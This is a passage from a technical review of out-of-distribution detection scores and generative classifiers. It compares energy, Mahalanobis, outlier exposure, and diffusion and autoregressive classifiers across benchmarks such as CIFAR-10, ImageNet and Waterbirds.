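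Energy and the maximum logit usually behave alike, because the log-sum-exp exceeds the maximum logit by −log(confidence), which is only 0.01 when the confidence is 0.99.

The Mahalanobis score comes from a generative model fitted to a discriminative classifier's representations. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues fit a bell curve to the representations of each class, with separate means but a shared covariance. Apart from constants, the score is the log density under the nearest class's curve. The score divides by the covariance, so a deviation counts for more where familiar inputs vary little. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, a deviation of 2 units from the class mean adds 1 to the squared distance along the first feature and 16 along the second.

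Lee and colleagues justify the bell curves by noting that a generative classifier of this kind has a softmax posterior, which extends Mitchell's result to many classes. But many joint distributions share the same posteriors, so a softmax network's features need not follow bell curves. Their better evidence is that picking the nearest class mean by this distance was about as accurate as using the network's softmax layer.

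With a CIFAR-10 network and SVHN as the OOD data, the Mahalanobis score lowered the FPR95 from 67.5% to 45.5%. Altering each test image slightly to raise its score and combining scores from several layers lowered it further, to 3.6%. But Lee and colleagues tuned both changes on a validation set that included images from the same OOD dataset. They report that tuning on deliberately altered training images worked about as well.

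### Reading a density off the logits

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, give the energy a generative meaning. They use the logits to define a joint distribution:

p(x,y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z, and therefore p(x) = Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Dividing the joint distribution by p(x) cancels Z and gives back the ordinary softmax. Nobody can compute Z for images, but as *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) points out, it is the same for every input, so leaving it out doesn't change how inputs rank. The log-sum-exp is then an unnormalised log p(x), and every discriminative classifier seems to contain a generative one.

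The catch is that ordinary training leaves this quantity undetermined. Take any function c(x) and add it to all the logits of x. The posteriors and the cross-entropy loss stay exactly the same, but the implied log density changes by c(x). If we choose

c(x) = s(x) − log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x))

then the implied log density becomes s(x), whatever function s we like. Two networks can therefore agree on every posterior and rank inputs in opposite orders. Cross-entropy training has no preference between them.

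For the two equal bell curves, the posterior depends on a score of 2x, which a network can produce with the logits x and −x. The log-sum-exp of these logits rises as x moves far from both curves, where the true density falls. Adding −x²/2 to both logits leaves the posterior unchanged but turns the log-sum-exp into the true log density, up to a constant.

| x | Confidence | Log-sum-exp of x and −x | Log-sum-exp after adding −x²/2 |
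|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.13 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 3.00 | −1.50 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 10.00 | −40.00 |

The two networks have the same loss on any training set, but an energy detector would treat x = 10 as the most familiar of the four inputs with the plain logits and reject it with the shifted ones.

Something other than the loss must determine c(x) in a real network. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) noticed that, for every feature in their network, the output weights across all classes summed to almost exactly zero. They attribute this to small starting weights and weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. Plain gradient descent on the cross-entropy leaves this sum unchanged, because each step pushes the correct class up by as much as it pushes the other classes down in total.

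If the weights sum to zero, the average logit is about the same for every input. Taking that average as zero, a little algebra gives

log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)) = −(1/K) Σₖ log p(k|x)

The right-hand side contains only posteriors, so the energy of such a network is another summary of p(y|x), with no separate information about p(x). With two classes, it ranks inputs exactly as confidence does. With three or more, the ranking can differ because energy also depends on the small probabilities. For example, the posteriors (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) give 3.1 and (0.98, 0.0199, 0.0001) give 4.4, although the confidence is the same.

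Liu and colleagues argue that energy is theoretically aligned with the input density because cross-entropy training lowers the energy of the training examples. That may well happen as the network becomes surer of their labels. But the loss has no term that raises the energy elsewhere, and in the bell-curve example the energy keeps falling far beyond the data.

Grathwohl and colleagues recognise that c(x) is free and propose to train it. Their model, JEM, maximises log p(y|x) + log p(x), using the log-sum-exp for the second term. Because Z is unknown, each training step needs artificial images drawn from the model, which they produce by starting from noise and repeatedly adjusting it towards higher density. JEM was 92.9% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary network of similar design. The table gives AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

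| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density from Glow, a normalizing flow | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Density from JEM | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Confidence of JEM | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Confidence of an ordinary classifier | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

JEM's density was far better than Glow's at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but JEM's confidence was better still on all three datasets. Making the energy a real density takes extra work, and the result isn't obviously the best measure of familiarity.

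### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer argue that these scores work, even though they don't measure density, because they detect the absence of familiar features. The units in the last hidden layer respond to patterns that helped to identify the known classes. An object from a new class tends to contain fewer of those patterns, so fewer units respond and the largest logit is smaller. New features have little effect on the scores because the network never learned to represent them.

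Some of the evidence comes from counting the units whose activation exceeds 1. In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, about ten units did so for images from the known classes, and about six did for images from the other four classes.

A logit could also be low because a new object activates units that count against the predicted class. To tell the two explanations apart, Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, such as dogs, boats and trains. They blurred the object in each photograph and left the background sharp. A unit whose activity changes after blurring must depend on the object. Its contribution to a logit is its activity multiplied by its weight, so they could work out which units made a logit low.

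In the photograph with the smallest maximum logit, out of 857 from seven new classes, the object-sensitive units contributed 7.5 less than their average for the predicted class. Units that respond to the object and favour the class accounted for 6.2 of this shortfall, and units that are normally quiet when the object is present and count against the class accounted for another 1.1. Only 0.13 came from units that respond to an object and count against the class, which is where evidence of novelty would appear. Across all 857 photographs, units that respond to the object and favour the class explained virtually all the variation in the score, but the score itself was weak, with an AUROC of only 0.67 in this test.

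They also derived three predictions from the hypothesis. One is that hiding a known object should make it look new. When they compared blurred known objects with sharp new ones, the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54.

Another is that the maximum logit should beat the Mahalanobis score, since it uses only the features that matter to each class, while the Mahalanobis score weights the features in the same way for every class. The table gives AUROCs for telling known classes from new ones in the same dataset. (ImageNette is a small subset of ImageNet. The two right-hand columns use 1,000 easier and 1,000 harder new classes.)

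| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNette | ImageNet, easier | ImageNet, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.883 | 0.757 | 0.814 | 0.818 | 0.732 |
| Confidence | 0.878 | 0.726 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.718 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.597 | 0.540 | 0.454 | 0.635 | 0.515 |

The gap between the Mahalanobis score and the other two is very large and contrasts with Lee and colleagues' results on house numbers. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in almost every respect, whereas new classes from the same dataset share its style and backgrounds. The maximum logit's lead over confidence is small by comparison, and on the three smaller datasets it is no larger than the variation between random splits.

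The remaining prediction is that training on extra classes should help, because it produces more informative features. A network trained on ten CIFAR-100 classes had an AUROC of 0.757. Adding 80 more classes to the training raised this to 0.886, even though the score still used only the ten original logits. The familiarity hypothesis isn't the only possible explanation, since a network with richer features might also represent new objects better. But the Mahalanobis score, which should benefit from better representations, reached only 0.588 with the extra classes.

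The hypothesis implies that the maximum logit will sometimes fail to flag unknown objects. For example, a photograph of a known object next to an unknown one will get a high maximum logit, because all the familiar features are there. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the separate objects first and scoring each on its own.

### Features that the output layer discards

*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to the output layer. A logit is a weighted sum of features, and each class gives almost no weight to many features that matter for other classes, so unusual activity in those features barely changes the logit. In one ImageNet network, photographs of one class had an average maximum logit of 8.96. The unknown photographs that the network most confidently assigned to that class averaged 8.14, even though their representations looked quite different.

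They call this the attenuation hypothesis, and their detector tries to recover the lost information:

1. It joins the representation h(x) and the list of weighted features for the predicted class into one long vector.
2. It measures the angle between this vector and the average one for training images of that class, and converts it to a similarity between 0 and 1.
3. It multiplies the similarity by the maximum logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

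The two groups of photographs then averaged 0.65 and 0.37, a much wider gap.

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested this on five ImageNet networks. Their measure is the area under a curve that plots the share of known images a system both accepts and labels correctly against the share of unknown images it accepts, over all thresholds. A larger area is better. The unknown images below come from NINCO, a collection built to exclude the ImageNet classes.

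| Network | Maximum logit | Confidence | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.625 | 0.664 | 0.699 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.677 | 0.717 | 0.761 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.782 |
| ViT-H | 0.709 | 0.755 | 0.803 |
| Hiera-H | 0.706 | 0.760 | 0.812 |

Confidence beat the maximum logit on every network, the reverse of Dietterich and Guyer's ranking. But the measure used in this comparison, unlike theirs, also penalises wrong labels on known images, which low confidence helps to catch. The test data may matter too, because Rabinowitz and colleagues cite a check that found more than 40% overlap with ImageNet's own classes in the easier and harder sets that Dietterich and Guyer used.

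The evidence that a detector needs both halves of the long vector is weaker than it appears from the headline results. On Hiera-H, the full method scored 0.812, compared with 0.807 for the weighted features alone and 0.809 for the plain representation alone. Most of the gain on Hiera-H seems to come from comparing an image with the average for its class. On ResNet-50, the weighted features alone did very badly (0.365), while the plain representation scored 0.681.

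Rabinowitz and colleagues also dispute one observation behind the familiarity hypothesis, that new classes have shorter representation vectors than known ones. An earlier detector, PostMax, relies on the opposite pattern. Some known classes have longer vectors than the new classes, and others have shorter ones.

In *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023) looked for new features using a type of network whose whole calculation, for any one input, reduces to a single linear map that can be laid over the image. The network has not accounted for the parts of the image that the map does not match. They added this mismatch to an ordinary distance from the training examples and reported up to 40% fewer missed anomalies on hard benchmarks. Averaged over eight datasets, the AUROC rose only from 0.939 for the best earlier method to 0.946 (the paper prints 0.953, which doesn't match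 its columns).

One of those datasets shows manufactured products with small defects, such as a scratch. Nearly all the familiar features are still present, so a familiarity score changes little. Their method reached 0.893 on this dataset, but an older detector that compares small patches of an image with stored patches from good products reached 0.991.

### How often the scores fail on large classifiers

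Li and colleagues make the broadest case against all these scores. In their three-class test, a detector using the Mahalanobis score could hardly tell dogs from cats. Confidence can fail in the same way. When they trained a small network on cars and trucks, it labelled dogs as trucks with almost the same spread of confidence as it had for real trucks.

They then tested 14 networks trained or adapted to classify ImageNet, including some pretrained on far larger datasets. The OOD images were ImageNet-OOD (photographs of other classes), Textures and iNaturalist. The average FPR95 was 66.5% when the score was confidence, and still above 60% when it was the maximum logit, energy or the entropy of the posterior. The table gives the FPR95 for five of the networks.

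| Network | ImageNet-OOD, confidence | ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit | Textures, confidence | Textures, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 84.6% | 71.0% | 57.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6% | 71.0% | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 68.6% | 68.5% | 54.3% | 44.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% |

A detector that guessed at random would have an FPR95 of 95%. Every network did better than that, so each carried some signal, but far too little to rely on. The Textures figures probably make the detectors look slightly worse than they are. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite a check that found that about 20% of the Textures images show ImageNet classes, and a good detector should accept those images.

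The results for language were worse. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on its own test data. On sentence pairs taken from image captions, the FPR95 was 95.0% to 95.7% for every score, which is no better than guessing. On pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles, it was 82.6% to 88.4%. The caption pairs have the same three possible labels as the training data, so this is covariate shift, and high confidence is appropriate when the classifier labels them correctly. The question pairs come from a different task, so their high acceptance rate is a failure.

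Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on both familiar and OOD representations, and even it made some errors. A detector with a curved boundary might make fewer, so Li and colleagues go too far in treating these errors as irreducible for any detector that uses the same features. The oracle also used only the last hidden layer. Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often separated OOD images better than the last one, so a network may compute useful features and then discard them before producing a label.

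Li and colleagues also studied features that are present but irrelevant. They reduced the representations to between 32 and 256 main directions of variation, choosing the number that best detected a given OOD dataset. This raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked for one OOD dataset could make detection worse on another. The 32 best directions for ImageNet-OOD hurt detection of both Textures and iNaturalist. A user who doesn't know what strange inputs to expect can't make this choice, so the missing-ratio problem also occurs in feature space.

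Combining scores doesn't solve this problem. Li and colleagues put the confidence and Mahalanobis scores on the same scale and added them. The sum helped some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two datasets.

### What larger models and other training methods change

Scale does help. With confidence alone as the score, the FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD fell from 83.2% for ResNet-18 to 56.2% for the largest DINOv2 model. With the maximum logit, the DINOv2 model's rate was 44.8%.

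Li and colleagues also compared 54 networks of nine designs. Up to an ImageNet accuracy of about 75%, detection of new classes improved almost linearly with accuracy. Above that, the pretraining data mattered more. Detection jumped for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet from which the ImageNet-OOD photographs come. These networks had already learned from the supposedly unfamiliar images, so the jump is weak evidence of how they would handle a class that is really new. Any model pretrained on a large part of the web may also have seen the images it is tested on, so its results are open to the same doubt.

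Li and colleagues are right that scale has not removed the problem. The largest model still accepted over 40% of the new-class photographs, and a better choice of features would have lowered that rate. But nobody trained these models to detect OOD inputs, and their signal still improves steadily as the features get richer, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that a classifier "cannot be expected" to identify such inputs.

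Changing the training method, without adding outliers, has helped less. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?*, divided ImageNet into 266 known and 266 new classes that look unlike each other, and compared eight training methods with several scores. Only one method consistently beat ordinary training with temperature scaling. It trains a network to label several images at once, then gives it copies of one test image and averages its predictions. With a large enough network, it did about as well as an ensemble of ordinary classifiers. Limiting how much the layers can stretch their inputs, as SNGP does, made no significant difference.

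### Outlier exposure

A more direct approach is to show the classifier examples of strange inputs during training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a term to the loss that rewards equal probabilities on a large set of outliers:

average of −log p(y|x) over the training data + λ × average of −(1/K) Σₖ log p(k|x′) over the outliers x′

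For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the outliers were photographs from a collection of 80 million small web images, with the CIFAR images removed. The outliers for larger photographs came from ImageNet-22K, and those for text were Wikipedia sentences. None of the outliers came from the test sets. The table gives the average AUROC of the confidence score.

| Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
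| SVHN | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 0.827 | 0.977 |
| TREC (questions) | 0.821 | 0.993 |
| SST (film reviews) | 0.616 | 0.893 |

These gains are much larger than those from any change of score. The training sometimes helped with inputs very different from the outliers used. For example, a classifier of house numbers trained with only natural photographs as outliers became better at rejecting emojis. The method also helped a density model. Training an autoregressive CIFAR-10 model to give the web images a lower density raised its AUROC against house numbers from 0.158 to 0.758.

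The choice of outliers matters greatly. When Hendrycks and colleagues used training images with added noise as the outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting new kinds of outlier. Exposing a CIFAR-100 classifier to CIFAR-10 hardly helped either. Variety seemed to matter more than quantity, since 50,000 of the web images worked nearly as well as the full collection.

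Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain this dependence by working out what a perfectly trained network would output. Let p(in|x) be the probability that x came from the training data and not from the outliers. With outlier exposure, the ideal posterior is

p(y|x) = p(in|x) p(y|x, in) + (1 − p(in|x)) / K

This has the same form as Meinke and Hein's combined model, except that a single network learns all of it. With ten classes, if the confidence in the label would be 99% for a familiar input, the overall confidence is 0.90 when p(in|x) is 0.9 and 0.19 when p(in|x) is 0.1.

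By Bayes' rule, p(in|x) depends on the ratio of the density of familiar inputs to the density of the training outliers. The network therefore estimates this ratio, which p(x) alone does not provide, but only for the outliers its designers chose. If later outliers come from a different distribution, the estimated ratio can be wrong for them.

Liu and colleagues instead train the energy, adding a penalty when a familiar input's energy is above one limit or an outlier's is below another. This makes the loss depend on c(x), and Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the ideal energy is then a rescaled p(in|x). On CIFAR-10, the trained energy had an average FPR95 of 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure and 33.0% for energy without outliers.

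A classifier with an extra class for everything else also estimates p(in|x), because the ideal probability of that class is 1 − p(in|x). Hendrycks and colleagues found such a class less effective than outlier exposure. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the methods performed about equally when trained in the same way, so the earlier gap probably came from details of training. They also found that a binary classifier trained to separate familiar images from outliers did well only if it shared its network with the ordinary classifier. Learning the class labels apparently produces features that also help to recognise outliers.

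Li and colleagues show how narrow an "other" class can be when its examples are narrow. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class. The network correctly classified bottles and cans as "other", but failed with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. This is an extreme case, with only two classes of outlier, and the web collections are far more varied.

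Outlier exposure can also reduce a classifier's accuracy on the classes it was trained to recognize. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network from scratch with photographs of 597 other classes as outliers. The network became better at detecting most kinds of new class, though not MNIST digits. Its accuracy fell by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced images of the ten known classes, and it also fell on ordinary test images. Hendrycks and colleagues had reported a negligible effect on ordinary accuracy, but they adjusted an already trained network for only ten passes through the data and chose λ to limit the loss of accuracy.

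The loss of accuracy is understandable, because a network that has learned to give equal probabilities to anything that doesn't look like CIFAR-10 may do the same with a truck photographed by a different camera. Some of the drop may also be specific to this experiment, since both the outliers and many of the differently sourced test images came from ImageNet. An ordinary classifier could be the safer choice for a user who mainly expects familiar objects under new conditions, even though it detects new classes less well.

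## Do generative classifiers err less when inputs change?

A detector can reject a strange input, but it can't improve the label a classifier gives to a familiar object under new conditions. Supporters of generative classifiers hope that modelling p(x|y), the likelihood of an input within each class, will do that too. They often call such classifiers more robust, a word that covers at least three different abilities:

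- Accuracy under covariate shift means still choosing the right known label when inputs change in appearance.
- Honest confidence means becoming less confident when mistakes become more common.
- Flagging a new class means recognising that none of the known labels fits.

A classifier can be good at detecting changed inputs without being better at labelling them. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues, 2020) describes a generative classifier for ImageNet that was no better than an ordinary network at labelling corrupted photographs. However, it was less overconfident and could detect many of the corruptions.

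### How a diffusion model classifies

Most recent work on accuracy under shift uses diffusion models, trained to remove noise from images when given the correct label. To classify a new image x, the system does the following:

1. It draws random noise ε and mixes it with the image to get √a·x + √(1 − a)·ε, where a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the image remains.
2. It gives the network the noisy image and one candidate label, and the network predicts the noise.
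3. It measures the squared difference between the predicted noise and the actual noise.
4. It repeats this with many noise samples and noise levels, and averages the errors.
5. It does the same for every other label and chooses the one with the lowest average error.

For example, suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.6, a is 0.64 and the noise is 0.5. The noisy pixel is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.78. Given the label "cat", the network's estimate of the original brightness might be 0.55, which implies noise of (0.78 − 0.8 × 0.55)/0.6, or about 0.57. Given "dog", its estimate might be 0.3, which implies noise of 0.90. The squared errors in the noise are about 0.004 and 0.16, so this pixel is evidence for "cat".

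With the right weighting of noise levels, the average error gives a lower bound on log p(x|y), so this procedure approximates Bayes' rule for equally common classes. In practice, weighting all noise levels equally gives more accurate labels than the true bound does (Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk, 2026, *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*), so the score that works best is not quite a log density.

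A discriminative network computes the logits of all the classes in a single run, but a diffusion classifier has to estimate a separate error for each class. With 250 noisy copies of the image per class and 1,000 classes, it would need 250,000 runs to label one image. A common shortcut is to use 25 copies for every class and then add more for the five with the lowest errors. Even with this shortcut and only 100 classes, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) estimate in *Your VAR Model Is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* that a diffusion classifier needs about 415,000 billion operations per image, roughly 100,000 times the 4.1 billion that a ResNet-50 needs.

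### Five tests of accuracy under shift

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested whether generative classifiers depend less on shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. They used five standard benchmarks:

- Waterbirds asks whether a bird is a land bird or a water bird. Most training images show the bird against a matching background.
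- CelebA asks whether a person has blond hair. Few blond people in the photographs are men, so a classifier may use gender as a shortcut.
- Camelyon17 contains tissue images from three hospitals for training and from another hospital for testing.
- FMoW contains satellite images that differ in region and date.
- CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic. The comments mention various demographic groups.

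The generative classifiers were diffusion models for the four image benchmarks and an autoregressive model for the comments. The table gives accuracy on data like the training data and on shifted data. For every benchmark except Camelyon17, the shifted figure is for the group on which the classifier does worst, such as blond men. "Best rival" is the highest shifted accuracy among four discriminative methods, three of them designed to reduce the use of shortcuts.

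| | Ordinary classifier, familiar | Ordinary classifier, shifted | Best rival, shifted | Generative, familiar | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

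The generative classifiers did best on all five kinds of shifted data, though they led by only half a point on CelebA. They also did better on familiar data in three cases. But on CivilComments, they did better on the worst group and almost 11 points worse overall. Most comments in that dataset are not toxic, so a classifier that labeled more comments toxic could show the same pattern without being any better at telling toxic comments from non-toxic ones.

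Li, Kumar and Pathak trained all the classifiers from scratch and chose their settings without using the shifted data, but the diffusion models relied on an image encoder that other researchers had trained on a larger collection. Replacing it with a simple encoder fitted to each dataset lowered the Waterbirds result from 79.4% to 61.7%, still far above that of any competing classifier, and raised the Camelyon17 result to 93.8%. Larger discriminative networks did not close the gap on Waterbirds.

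### Why modelling the input might discourage shortcuts

The proposed explanation is that a discriminative classifier can use a shortcut to label most of its training examples correctly and confidently. The loss on those examples then falls close to zero, so training on them no longer improves the network's features. The network reduces the remaining loss by memorising the few examples that the shortcut gets wrong. A generative classifier has to predict the whole input, so it must keep learning other features after it has learned the shortcut.

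Li, Kumar and Pathak checked this explanation on CivilComments by measuring how strongly each training example influenced the network's weights. The influence of typical examples soon faded in the discriminative network but grew slightly in the generative one. This result fits the explanation but supports it only weakly. A generative model can always raise the likelihood of a single text a little further, so typical examples could keep influencing the weights even if the network were learning nothing useful about the label.

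The generative classifier is an autoregressive model that puts the label before the words. In a second, more informative experiment, moving the label to the end made the same network learn p(x) from the words and p(y|x) from the label.

| What the network learned | Familiar data | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| p(y\|x) only | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| p(x) and p(y\|x) | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| p(x\|y) | 79.8% | 61.4% |

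As in the two-mailbox example, p(x) p(y|x) and p(x|y) p(y) are the same joint distribution. Learning it as p(x) p(y|x) made no difference to accuracy on the worst group, but learning it as p(x|y) p(y) raised that accuracy by 26 points. Modelling the whole input was therefore not enough. If the explanation is right, the gain came from predicting each part of the input from the label.

### When each kind of classifier wins

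Li, Kumar and Pathak used artificial data to study when the generative approach helps. They compared logistic regression with discriminant analysis, which fits a bell curve to each class. The data have two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A core feature follows a bell curve with mean y and standard deviation 0.15, so it separates the classes almost perfectly. A shortcut feature has the same sign as y in 90% of cases and the opposite sign in the rest. Another 1,024 features are pure noise.

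Discriminant analysis relies little on the shortcut because it gives the core feature a much larger weight. When features are uncorrelated within each class, each feature's weight follows Mitchell's formula, the difference between the feature's class means divided by its variance. The core feature's weight is 2/0.0225, or about 89. If the shortcut is always +1 or −1, its class means are 0.8 and −0.8 and its variance is 0.36, so its weight is 1.6/0.36, or about 4.4. The core feature therefore decides nearly every case.

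In the paper's experiments, discriminant analysis gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands to do the same. When there are more features than examples, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. Logistic regression converges to the set that leaves the widest gap between the classes, and the shortcut and the noise both help widen that gap.

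Making the core feature less reliable reverses the result. When its standard deviation is 0.6, its weight in discriminant analysis falls to 5.6, not much more than the shortcut's 4.4. The classifier is then wrong 37% of the time when the shortcut points the wrong way, even with unlimited data. Logistic regression would give the shortcut its correct weight, only 2.2, and would be wrong 16% of the time. Discriminant analysis does worse because it assumes that each feature follows a bell curve within each class, and the shortcut takes only two values. In the experiments with this less reliable core feature, discriminant analysis also did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data.

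Which classifier did better also depended on the strength of the noise. When the noise was strong, discriminative training overfitted and the generative classifier usually did better on both familiar and shifted data. When it was weak, the discriminative classifier did better on both. In some settings in between, the discriminative classifier did better on familiar data and the generative one did better under shift, as on CelebA and CivilComments. Li, Kumar and Pathak conclude that neither kind is always better. They matched the five benchmarks to these patterns only after seeing the results, so users can't yet rely on the analysis to choose a classifier for a new dataset.

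### Is denoising responsible?

If modelling p(x|y) makes a classifier more robust, other generative models should show the same benefit. Chen and colleagues tested this with a visual autoregressive (VAR) model, which predicts an image from coarse to fine, as a series of codes at increasing resolution. It gives a likelihood in one run per class, so it is much cheaper than a diffusion model. The table gives accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes and on four altered collections. (ImageNet-R shows artistic renditions, ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions and settings, and ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong.)

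| | ImageNet | Sketches | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (discriminative) | 91.9% | 45.5% | 44.0% | 34.7% | 2.0% |
| ViT-B/16 (discriminative) | 94.2% | 52.0% | 52.5% | 36.3% | 21.7% |
| Diffusion | 90.3% | 53.7% | 38.3% | 29.4% | 16.2% |
| VAR, improved version | 89.3% | 34.0% | 33.1% | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Normalizing flow | 51.1% | 14.6% | 13.2% | 4.0% | 3.2% |

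The diffusion and VAR classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but the diffusion classifier was 20 points more accurate on sketches. Chen and colleagues infer that the diffusion classifier's robustness probably comes from learning to remove noise rather than from the generative objective. The flow classifier adds little to this argument because it was already inaccurate on ordinary photographs.

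The diffusion classifier's advantage over discriminative networks is also limited. On ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, it did worse than both discriminative networks in the table. Its 1.7-point lead over the ViT on sketches is within the margin of error, because the test used only ten images per class. Training on noisy images did not guarantee robustness either. A rectified-flow model, which is closely related to diffusion and also learns from noisy images, was 50.3% accurate on ordinary photographs and 3.9% on sketches.

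Sudakov and colleagues found an autoregressive classifier that beats a diffusion classifier. Most autoregressive image models predict the parts of an image in a fixed order. The researchers used one that had learned to predict them in any order, and averaged its log-likelihoods over 20 random orders. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the largest version was 45.9% accurate on sketches, compared with 36.7% for a diffusion model of similar size and 35.4% for DINOv2, a strong discriminative baseline. It was also up to 25 times faster than the diffusion classifier.

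The gain came largely from averaging. With a smaller version of the model, a single random order gave 28.9% accuracy on sketches, slightly worse than a model trained on one fixed order (30.1%). Averaging over five orders gave 38.3%, and over 20 orders 40.9%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs also rose, from 67.0% to 76.9%. Each order makes the model classify an image from different partial views, so a misleading detail has less influence on the average.

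This counts against the idea that only denoising can produce the benefit. The largest model was trained on slightly noisy codes, but the noise barely changed a smaller version's accuracy on sketches (40.6% with noise and 40.9% without). The two explanations are related, however, because Sudakov and colleagues show that averaging over orders amounts to the objective of masked diffusion, in which a model restores hidden parts of an image. Chen and colleagues also raised their original VAR classifier's accuracy on sketches from 36.0% to 40.4% by averaging over slightly noisy copies of each image. It seems plausible that robustness comes from combining many predictions based on incomplete or damaged versions of the input. The generative objective makes it easy to combine predictions this way, but the VAR results suggest that the objective doesn't ensure this happens.

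### A partial replication

Sudakov and colleagues also repeated three of the five benchmarks, comparing their method and a diffusion classifier with vision transformers trained from scratch. The table shows accuracy on the shifted data for the smaller of their two model sizes, next to the discriminative results of Li, Kumar and Pathak, who used ResNets.

| | Ordinary transformer | Diffusion | Order-averaged autoregressive | Ordinary ResNet | Best ResNet method |
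|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 34.2% | 60.1% | 60.0% | 50.5% | 68.9% |
| Camelyon17 | 58.1% | 58.6% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| FMoW | 13.7% | 28.1% | 27.6% | 27.5% | 31.8% |

Diffusion again did much better than the transformers on CelebA and FMoW, but its advantage on Camelyon17 almost disappeared. With the larger models, it did slightly worse on Camelyon17 than the ordinary transformer.

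The replication looks weaker when its results are compared with the ResNet columns. On FMoW, both generative classifiers only matched an ordinary ResNet, and on CelebA the best ResNet method beat both. This comparison is rough because the two studies trained their models differently. But vision transformers usually need a lot of data, so a weak baseline may explain much of the apparent benefit of generative classification in the newer study.

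### Backgrounds and large objects

Modelling the whole input can create shortcuts as well as discourage them. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) compared Stable Diffusion 2, a text-to-image model, with OpenCLIP, a discriminative model that matches images with captions. Both used the same text encoder, and neither received further training. Each model had to choose the correct caption for an image.

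The diffusion classifier was less likely than OpenCLIP to confuse the properties of two objects. A classifier shown a strawberry beside a banana might choose "a yellow strawberry" because the image contains yellow. On natural images of this kind, the diffusion classifier chose the other fruit's color 64% of the time, compared with 87% for OpenCLIP. However, the diffusion classifier lost far more accuracy when the background changed, and it depended more on which object was largest and which one the caption named first.

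A likely reason is that a diffusion classifier adds up its denoising errors over the whole image, so a large background or object can outweigh a small object that determines the right answer. Training on labelled examples can reduce this problem if the background doesn't reliably predict the label, which may be why the generative classifier did well on Waterbirds. Whether generative classifiers avoid shortcuts therefore depends on the shortcut and on how the classifier is used.

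### How small differences produce extreme confidence

Adding up evidence over thousands of pixel values also affects confidence. For two equally common classes, the log posterior odds are log p(x|1) − log p(x|0). In an autoregressive model, this difference is a sum with one term for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

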